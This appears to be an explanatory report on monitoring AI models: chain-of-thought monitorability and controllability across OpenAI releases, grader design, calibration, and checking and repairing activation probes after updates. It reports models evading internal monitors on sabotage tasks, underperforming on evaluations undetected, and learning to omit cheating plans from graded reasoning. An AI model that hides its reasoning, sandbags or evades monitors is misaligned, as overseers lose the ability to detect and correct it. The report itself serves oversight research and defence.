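Intervention tests can mislead when comparing releases because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a model may give the hinted answer when it would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 with one. If the hint never turns the model away from B, it caused only about 20 of those 50 answers, so a model that mentioned the hint exactly when it mattered would mention it in 40% of them. If an updated model chose B in only 10 runs without the hint and still in 50 with it, mentioning the hint exactly when it mattered would give 80%.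 An evaluator who ignored the runs without hints would wrongly conclude that the new model's reasoning had become twice as informative.

OpenAI's results in December 2025 were mostly reassuring. Monitoring a model's reasoning was much more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

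The researchers also followed two large reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and did not fall much afterwards. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that much more training might still cause a decline.

Model size had a clearer effect. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to run the small model this way a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

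Asking the model afterwards about what it had done, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped the monitor. This helped more when the monitor could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up question than when it saw only the answer. A developer who asks an updated model what it did may therefore learn more by reading that reasoning too.

OpenAI later released data and code for the evaluations and added results to its system cards (published safety reports) for models from o3 to GPT-5.4. Outsiders can now compare these releases on the same tests.

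### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI began to report a related property, controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. In one test, the model must answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, remarked on the mistake, and then used it four more times. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this limitation as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

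By September this had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the rates for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens as 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The March figures are not directly comparable because they are for longer reasoning, which models control less well. But the rise over these three releases is too large to dismiss as noise.

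On 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The researchers found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

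Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with lower levels than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade. But Financial Express reports that monitorability fell further under those instructions, so some of the decrease must have occurred without them.

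OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or a less effective monitor. The overview does not explain how much the flags depended on written reasoning, so the decrease is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be if monitorability had stayed the same.

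The causes are only partly known. Inc. Russia, describing an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, reports that newer models can solve hard problems with fewer written steps. Architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation also contributed. According to the study, a model's control over its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors, so controllability is an indirect sign of risk.

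Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written tokens. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites several safety experts who feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. The experts did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

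The trend continued with a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring "in some tests". thezvi concludes that the method has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. This may be too pessimistic for now, since thezvi also notes that monitors could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts if they had access to both the reasoning and the actions.

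OpenAI has also described monitorability in different ways. The 2025 definition covers any property of interest, including harmless ones. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the decrease in monitorability as a loss of incriminating information in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines the term as how reliably monitors detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from reasoning and actions. An agent that copied confidential files without mentioning it in its reasoning would count as less monitorable by the Astra description, but it could still count as monitorable by the November definition because the copying would show up in its actions. Anyone comparing two releases should check what each figure measured.

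### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the grader can read the coding agent's reasoning and deducts points when it finds a plan to cheat. The agent could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training may produce either because both get the same score. Similarly, models trained against a frozen probe stopped triggering it but kept giving harmful answers.

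OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

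A developer can put training pressure on a signal without meaning to, even when it owns both the model and the monitor. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally had access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI investigated and argued that the runs had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

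Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct pressure on it. Length limits and rewards for the final answer still affect what a model writes, so hiding it can't guarantee that the reasoning will stay monitorable.

### Confidence before and after post-training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that token can serve as a measure of the model's confidence, and other software may act on that measure. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right; for example, about 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct.

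Suppose a company publishes a model's answers automatically when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. For simplicity, suppose the stated confidence is always either 0.9 or 0.6. The company then switches to a further-trained version of the model and runs the same 1,000 questions through it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9 | 500, of which 450 correct | 900, of which 720 correct |
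| Answers at 0.6 | 500, of which 300 correct | 100, of which 50 correct |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| Wrong answers published without review | 50 | 180 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0.10 |

The new version is more accurate, so an ordinary benchmark would show an improvement. But a probability of 0.9 now indicates an 80% chance of being right, and the company publishes more than three times as many errors. Both versions output numbers between 0 and 1, so the software that compares them with 0.9 cannot detect the difference.

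OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed this kind of change in a real model. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it less well afterward. GPT-4 and its training methods are now old, so the result is better evidence that the change can happen than of how large it is in current models.

One plausible reason is that the two stages of training reward different things. Take a set of similar questions with two possible answers, where the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and the model can't tell which times those are. Let q be the probability it gives to that answer. Pretraining minimizes the average of a logarithmic penalty,

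−(0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q))

which is smallest at q = 0.6, so the best probability is also the calibrated one. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one has an expected reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is largest at q = 1. The model earns most by always giving its preferred answer, although that answer is wrong 40% of the time. Under this reward alone, the probability would stop indicating the chance of being right and indicate only which answer the model had learned to choose. Real post-training usually includes other terms that limit how far the model moves, so the effect need not be this extreme.

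A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 90% sure. This signal is separate from the token probability. The model generates the "90%" like any other text, so an owner who relies on such statements has to check them separately against the model's accuracy.

### Written text compared with activations

A text monitor is easier than a probe to carry over to a new model. If the new model's activations have a different length, a frozen probe stops with an error, but a monitor that reads English works immediately, even on another company's model. OpenAI could run its evaluations on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking because both provide their full reasoning as text.

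The same convenience can hide a change of meaning. Replacing a model forces the owner of a probe to collect new activations and labels, which would probably reveal a problem. The owner of a text monitor has no such reason to check. The new model's reasoning may look sensible to someone who reads a sample, even if the model left out a step. An encoding change or a concept change can defeat a probe, but a text monitor can also fail because the model no longer writes the relevant step. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

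Activations are available at every token, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning, and OpenAI now monitors both activations and written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers read the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. As in Anthropic's two-stage monitor, an update that weakens the first stage also limits what the second can catch.

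## Checking and repairing a monitor after an update

After an update, a probe's owner needs to know whether it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones and whether its threshold still gives the intended error rates. A heartbeat check only confirms that the probe is running. Most available checks rerun prompts that the owner stored before the update and need no new labels, but each misses some failures that another would catch.

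### What each check can find

Shire and Kim compared several checks on their first group of updates, which all start from a base model. They tested probes at every second layer, giving 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer. A combination counts as damaged if the monitor failed open or closed at the frozen threshold. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

| Check | What the owner needs | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared | What it misses |
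|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Stored harmful and harmless prompts with labels | 1.9% | 100% | A shift of all scores |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | Any prompts, run through both models | No figure | No figure | Movement along the probe's weights |
| Distribution test on scores | Stored harmless prompts and their old scores | 96.6% | 54.3% | Lost detection |
| Estimated false-positive rate | Stored harmless prompts and their old scores | 91.8% | 89.8% | Lost detection |
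| Counted false-positive rate | Stored harmless prompts and their old scores | 93.6% | 88.6% | Lost detection |
| Canary prompts | Secret, labelled harmful prompts | No figure | No figure | Extra false alarms, and harms the canaries don't cover |

The AUROC rule raises a flag if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70, the cutoffs from Duan's benchmark. It flagged two of the 156 combinations, both damaged. An owner should therefore act on a flag but can't conclude anything from its absence. This comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage because damage here means a changed false-positive rate, which AUROC by design doesn't measure. The rule would have flagged many of Duan's fine-tunes, where a new threshold could not have repaired the probes. It is still worth running if the owner has the labelled prompts.

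Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without using a probe. For each model, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts. It then scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree, with 1 as perfect agreement. The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the frozen probe's false-positive rate tripled. The Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% never scored below 0.918.

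CKA misses such failures. It subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the models, so adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the score, even if it pushes thousands of harmless prompts over the threshold. Rotating all the activations doesn't change the score either, but it can ruin a frozen probe.

The distribution test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the old and new scores of the stored harmless prompts. For every possible score, it compares the share of prompts below that score before and after the update, and it takes the largest difference. With a thousand prompts, it can detect small differences, even those in the middle of the distribution, which are too far from the threshold to affect the error rate. It therefore finds nearly all the damage but also flags almost half of the undamaged combinations.

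Shire and Kim's own check, the estimated false-positive rate, estimates the share of harmless scores above the threshold. Like the two-moment model, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before and after the update, but it assumes the scores are normally distributed instead of adjusting the old ones. It raises a flag if the estimated share has at least doubled or fallen to half or less.

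An owner can also count how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold before and after the update. In the study, this was about as accurate as the estimate, and it doesn't assume a normal distribution. However, at a 1% rate the count depends on roughly ten prompts out of a thousand, while the estimate uses all thousand scores.

Two-thirds of the combinations in the study were damaged, which is probably more than most owners will see. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates damage a monitor. If both checks were as accurate as in the study, the estimated-rate check would flag about nine of those ten and nine of the other 90. The distribution test would flag nearly all ten, but it would also raise about 41 false alarms, and an owner might stop investigating them.

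The estimated-rate check did even better on the Mistral fine-tunes, where it flagged 95.9% of the damaged combinations and cleared 98.8% of the rest. It did worse on some individual updates, such as the one to Qwen2.5-7B, where it found only about one in three of the few damaged layers. These figures have no confidence intervals, and many of the combinations share a model, so small differences between checks mean little.

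### Why harmless prompts cannot show lost detection

A false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless prompts. If an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts but doesn't change those of harmless ones, the monitor detects fewer harmful prompts. The count, the estimate and the distribution test all give the same result as before, because none of them uses a harmful prompt.

The public update from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a mild effect. At the frozen threshold, the false-positive rate hardly changed, but detection fell from 74% to 70%.

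The owner therefore also needs labelled harmful prompts, and should count how many the probe flags at the threshold in use. The owner should count separately for each kind of harm, because an overall average can hide the probe's failure to detect one kind. Harmful prompts that the owner keeps secret for this test are called canary prompts. If they leak into training data, an updated model may treat them differently from similar prompts it has never seen, and the test would no longer represent real requests.

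Shire and Kim tested canaries on 30 models that they had altered to make the probe score one category of harmful prompts lower. They kept 47 to 99 canaries for each of three categories and flagged a model if detection in any category fell far enough. In eight of the more strongly altered models, the probe's detection rate in the targeted category fell by at least 10 percentage points, both at the old threshold and at a re-set one. The canaries flagged all eight, including some that neither AUROC nor the estimated false-positive rate had flagged.

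This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers designed the canary check after they had seen the results for the altered models. It gave no false alarms on 603 tests of unaltered models, but only because they had set its cutoff to prevent them.

Canaries are also better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. Suppose an owner has 50 canaries for a category, and an update makes the probe miss 10% of the category that it used to catch. On average the probe will flag five fewer canaries, but the drop could easily be anywhere from one to nine, giving an estimated loss of 2 to 18 percentage points. In the study, the loss estimated from the canaries was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured loss in only five of nine cases.

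Whoever controls the update or the stored reference prompts can defeat some of these checks.

### Deciding which monitors to recheck first

A company may run probes for several properties on several versions of a model. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe will lose after an update, using only information available before anyone has tested the updated model. That information includes the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and the distance between the two groups of activations the probe separates.

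Duan tested the predictor on kinds of cases missing from its training data and compared it with the best of eight lookup tables, which give the average loss for similar cases. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and measured losses, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| Missing from the training data | Best lookup table | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 updates | 0.63 | 0.72 |
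| One of the four monitored properties | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One of the six families of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

An owner who has time to recheck only 30% of the probes finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big AUROC losses by following the predictor's order than by using the simpler orderings.

The result for families of updates may be too optimistic. Duan counts LoRA with separate matrices and LoRA with merged matrices as two families, but they damaged almost exactly the same probes. When one was missing from the training data, the predictor could still learn from the other. The gain on an unseen model, the case many owners would face, was small and fell short of the margin Duan had set for success.

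Duan describes the predictor as "triage, not certification", and it predicts only AUROC. None of the 18 main tests in which Shire and Kim measured thresholds had an AUROC loss that Duan would call a big drop, so the predictor couldn't have identified the 11 that failed. Checking the thresholds directly takes little work, because one run of the stored prompts through the updated model produces activations at every layer, which can be used to score every probe that uses those prompts. The predictor is more useful when rechecking a probe takes human work, such as labelling new responses.

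### Re-setting the threshold

When a probe still ranks prompts well but raises too many or too few alarms, the simplest repair is a new threshold. The owner runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and picks the threshold that gives the target false-alarm rate. This needs no new labels, but an owner who stored only the prompts' scores can't do it.

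Shire and Kim tried this on the nine tests in their first group, eight of which had failed closed. The target false-positive rate was 1%, and the average rate afterwards was between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Those averages come from a thousand redraws of the prompts, whereas an owner re-sets the threshold once, with one set. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. The number of prompts in such a sample that belong to the true top 1% varies from sample to sample, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of

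√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations, or roughly 4 to 16 prompts. The true false-positive rate at the new threshold therefore lies between roughly 0.4% and 1.6% (an exact calculation gives 0.5% to 1.7%). On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that means 4,000 to 16,000 false alarms a day. With 5,000 stored prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

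An owner who must keep the false-positive rate from exceeding 1% should choose a stricter threshold, such as the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores. The true rate would then exceed 1% only if the sample contained four or fewer prompts from the highest-scoring 1% of all such prompts, which happens about 3% of the time. The stricter threshold lowers the expected false-positive rate to about 0.5%, but it also reduces detection somewhat.

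A new threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate either. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, detection stayed below its old level on both sets of prompts. On WildGuardMix, it was 63%, compared with 71% before. In the other tests, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose above it.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless requests that the monitor currently receives. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four kinds of probe to detect harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and set each threshold for 1% false positives on a calibration set. On separate test responses from the same model, which had not been updated, the false positive rates were 2.5% to 6.8%. With a 5% target, they were 10% to 19%. For one probe, the error was about as large as the damage from all but the worst updates that Shire and Kim measured. According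 to them, *The base case* found the same weakness after an update, when the prompts used to reset the threshold came from a different population.

The owner could solve this problem with live traffic if they knew which requests were harmless. Without labels, they can set the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before the update. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and before the update the probe flagged seven of these along with ten harmless ones. The owner would set the new threshold so that the probe still flags 17 of every 1,000 requests. In the study, this worked well as long as the share of harmful requests stayed at 1%.

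But a monitor repaired this way catches a smaller share of harmful requests when people start sending more of them. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, 17 alarms can cover at most 34% of them. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

### Re-standardising the inputs

The probe standardises each number in the activation using that number's own mean and standard deviation. The owner can also remeasure these on the new model and keep the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. If the update mainly shifted or stretched the activations, this should bring the scores back to roughly where they were.

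How well a repair works depends heavily on the prompts used to make it. When Shire and Kim used the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target, and in eight of nine tests it was worse than with no repair.

For example, suppose one position in the activation averages 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. The original mean, from a balanced set, was 2, so a typical harmless prompt was 2 below the mean. On traffic that is 99% harmless, the new mean is 0.04. A typical harmless prompt is now only 0.04 below the mean, almost where a prompt halfway between the two groups used to be, so its score rises.

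Re-standardising therefore needs the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts that the owner used to build the probe. Unlike a new threshold, it adjusts each position separately, so it could also repair some loss of ranking. An owner with the balanced set will probably have enough harmless prompts to reset the threshold as well, and should do so because resetting it directly targets the false-positive rate.

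### Realignment

If the probe ranks inputs less accurately after the update, the owner can try to map the new activations into the old model's space. This realignment requires activations from both models on the same unlabelled prompts, so the owner has to save the old activations or keep the old model. The owner then fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h close to the old activation for the same prompt, and the old probe scores Ah instead of h.

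For a linear probe, this adds nothing to the cost of running the monitor, because

w · (Ah) + b = (Aᵀw) · h + b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The owner can calculate the new weights Aᵀw once and use them from then on. In effect, realignment retrains a linear probe without labels.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from the benchmark. Of these, 105 were not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counts as successful if it recovers at least half the lost AUROC or brings AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71.

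The results were much better than the standard required. Probes for harmful requests had a base AUROC of 0.951, and realignment brought them to between 0.954 and 0.958. Probes for personal data started at 0.855 and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. As controls, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation or fitted it to mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

Shire and Kim reached a less favourable conclusion when they tested whether realignment brought the false-positive rate at the old threshold within a factor of 1.5 of its target. They tested 27 cases, nine from each of the two groups of public updates and nine fine-tunes. Realignment failed in all 27 with a map fitted by ridge regression, which fits a matrix while keeping its entries small, and in 13 with a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections.

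The two findings are compatible. Realignment also preserved AUROC in all of Shire and Kim's cases, but their frozen probes, unlike Duan's, had not lost any meaningful amount of it, so their ranking did not need repair. Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so some of the 111 repaired probes may still raise far too many or too few alarms.

Duan adds that no repaired probe needed its scores recalibrated. However, the success criterion was based on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Ordinary recalibration preserves that order, so the criterion could hardly have revealed a need for recalibration.

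The difference between the two kinds of map has no settled explanation. One possible reason is that a regression's predictions usually vary less than the values they predict, which would narrow the spread of scores and change how many reach the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this idea and got mixed results. They had also fitted these maps on harmless prompts alone, which may have made the task harder. When they fitted the ridge map on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it did at least as well at the chosen layer as making no repair in all seven updates.

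Realignment can also fail to restore how well a probe ranks prompts. Shire and Kim report that in *Fighting the drift*, realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes, but the realigned probe sometimes fell short of the refitted one or did worse than the frozen one. An owner who realigns a probe should check its AUROC on labelled prompts, then set a new threshold using the realigned scores.

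### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos proposed a more durable kind of probe in October 2026. The owner has to build it before the update, so it can't rescue an existing monitor. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v, the angle is

arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe learns from these lists. In the version that worked best after updates, u and v combine activations from several layers.

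They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples to refuse unsafe requests. The probes had to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest.

| Model and update | AUROC lost by ordinary probes | AUROC lost by multi-layer anchored probes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, four-bit quantization | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| 3 billion weights, fine-tuning | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
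| 7 billion weights, four-bit quantization | 0.002 | None |
| 7 billion weights, fine-tuning | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The anchored probe's advantage may not come entirely from its anchors. The figures for ordinary probes are averages over six single-layer probes, while the anchored probe reads all six layers together. When anchored probes read one layer at a time, they lost more AUROC than ordinary probes in all four fine-tuning comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model, by a wide margin in one (0.130 against 0.081). A fairer comparison would use an ordinary probe that also reads all six layers together.

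Anchors should help when activations rotate if the anchors rotate too, because applying the same rotation to every activation leaves the angles between them unchanged. In these tests, however, the anchors kept their activations from the old model. Recomputing them on the updated model didn't reliably help the multi-layer probes, and in one case it increased the loss from 0.036 to 0.065. The cause of their stability is therefore still unclear.

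A list of angles has the same length for models of any size, so an anchored probe can also be moved to a model whose activations have a different length. An ordinary frozen probe would stop with an error there. Anchored probes for detecting unsafe responses reached an AUROC of 0.864 on one set of prompts and 0.836 on another after being moved to another model, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the target model. Some transfers failed. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct was close to chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

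The update tests report only AUROC, so they don't show whether a frozen threshold would keep working. An owner should still check an anchored probe's false-positive rate after every update.

### Refitting

Refitting means training the probe again on labelled activations from the updated model. It is the most thorough of these repairs and often takes less work than owners might expect. A label such as "harmful request" describes the prompt, so the owner can run the original training prompts through the updated model and reuse their labels. A probe that monitors the model's own answers takes more work to refit, because the updated model writes different answers, which somebody has to label.

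A probe doesn't need refitting if only its threshold is off. Shire and Kim found that refitting changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002 across 16 sets of probes, while the frozen thresholds were often far off target. Refitting has more to recover when a probe's ranking of examples is badly damaged, as it was in Duan's fine-tunes.

The new probe has new weights, so its scores are on a different scale and the old threshold no longer applies. The owner has to set a new one, preferably using harmless prompts that were held out of the refit. If training has changed the model's concept of harm, the refitted probe may have learned a different feature that happens to match the old labels. Testing it on kinds of harmful prompts that were missing from its training data could help reveal this.

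### Making revalidation a condition of release

A company that controls both the model and the monitor can run all of these checks before the update reaches anyone. Duan recommends revalidating monitors by default after any fine-tuning, and doing spot checks after quantization. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update, at the target rate in use. Their rule is also safer for quantization, because Duan's evidence that quantization does little harm covers ranking, not thresholds.

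A release condition turns this advice into a contract test for the monitor. For example, the company could hold back an update until:

- the false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts is between half and double its target;
- AUROC on stored labelled prompts has fallen by less than 0.05;
- detection has fallen by less than 10 percentage points in every category of canary prompts.

The limits should account for the size of each sample. If the true alarm rate on harmless prompts is 1%, a test on 1,000 fresh ones will produce five or fewer alarms about 7% of the time, and 20 or more about 0.3% of the time. A working monitor will therefore occasionally appear to have failed open. A second sample would usually show whether it has.

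If the update fails a condition, the company can repair the monitor and test it again. The new test should use different prompts from the repair, because a threshold reset using 1,000 prompts will always appear to meet its target on those same prompts.

### Limiting change during training

Developers could also try to keep training from disturbing the monitor. Many training methods already include a penalty for changing the model's output too much. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* minimizes

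probe loss + β × KL(old model's output, new model's output)

where KL measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the old model's on ordinary requests, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty helped to preserve the models' general abilities, but it did not keep the frozen probes reliable. The training in that study pushed directly against the probes, which ordinary updates don't do. Even so, a limit on output leaves the model free to produce the same words from different activations.

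A limit on how far activations move would be more direct, but it would have to apply to movement along the probe's weights. A cap on overall movement could block harmless changes and still allow a small movement in that direction. The Llama update with a CKA similarity of 0.993 would have met almost any cap based on CKA, yet the probe's false-positive rate tripled.

A developer could instead penalize changes in the probe's scores on a set of reference prompts. This might keep the threshold accurate for those prompts, but it would make the monitor part of the training objective. The model could learn to keep the scores steady on the reference prompts while they drifted on others, so the owner would need to test the monitor on separate prompts. Duan mentions existing methods that protect refusal directions or safety-related layers during fine-tuning. These methods are meant to preserve the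 model's safe behaviour, and a probe may read a different direction.

### Notice to deployers who do not schedule the update

Shire and Kim assume that the monitor's owner didn't schedule the update and doesn't know when it will arrive or what data went into it. A release condition set by the developer won't help this owner unless the developer knows about the probe. The owner needs access to the new version early enough to run the stored prompts and re-set the threshold before switching over. If the old version stays available during this period, the owner could also collect the paired activations for realignment.

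An update notice should cover changes to default instructions and settings as well as weights. Some of the releases that Shire and Kim tested also added or reworded a default block of instructions, or changed settings such as how the model encodes word positions. Any of these changes can alter an activation, and an owner who was told only about new weights would look for the cause in the wrong place.

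An owner who can't rely on the developer to announce updates can watch for them independently. A small program could run the same few prompts every hour and compare the probe's scores with stored values. The comparison needs some tolerance, because hardware alone can change the numbers slightly. In Shire and Kim's comparison of two processors, the activations from identical weights matched exactly at only one of 17 layers. A larger change in the scores would be a reason to run the full set of checks.
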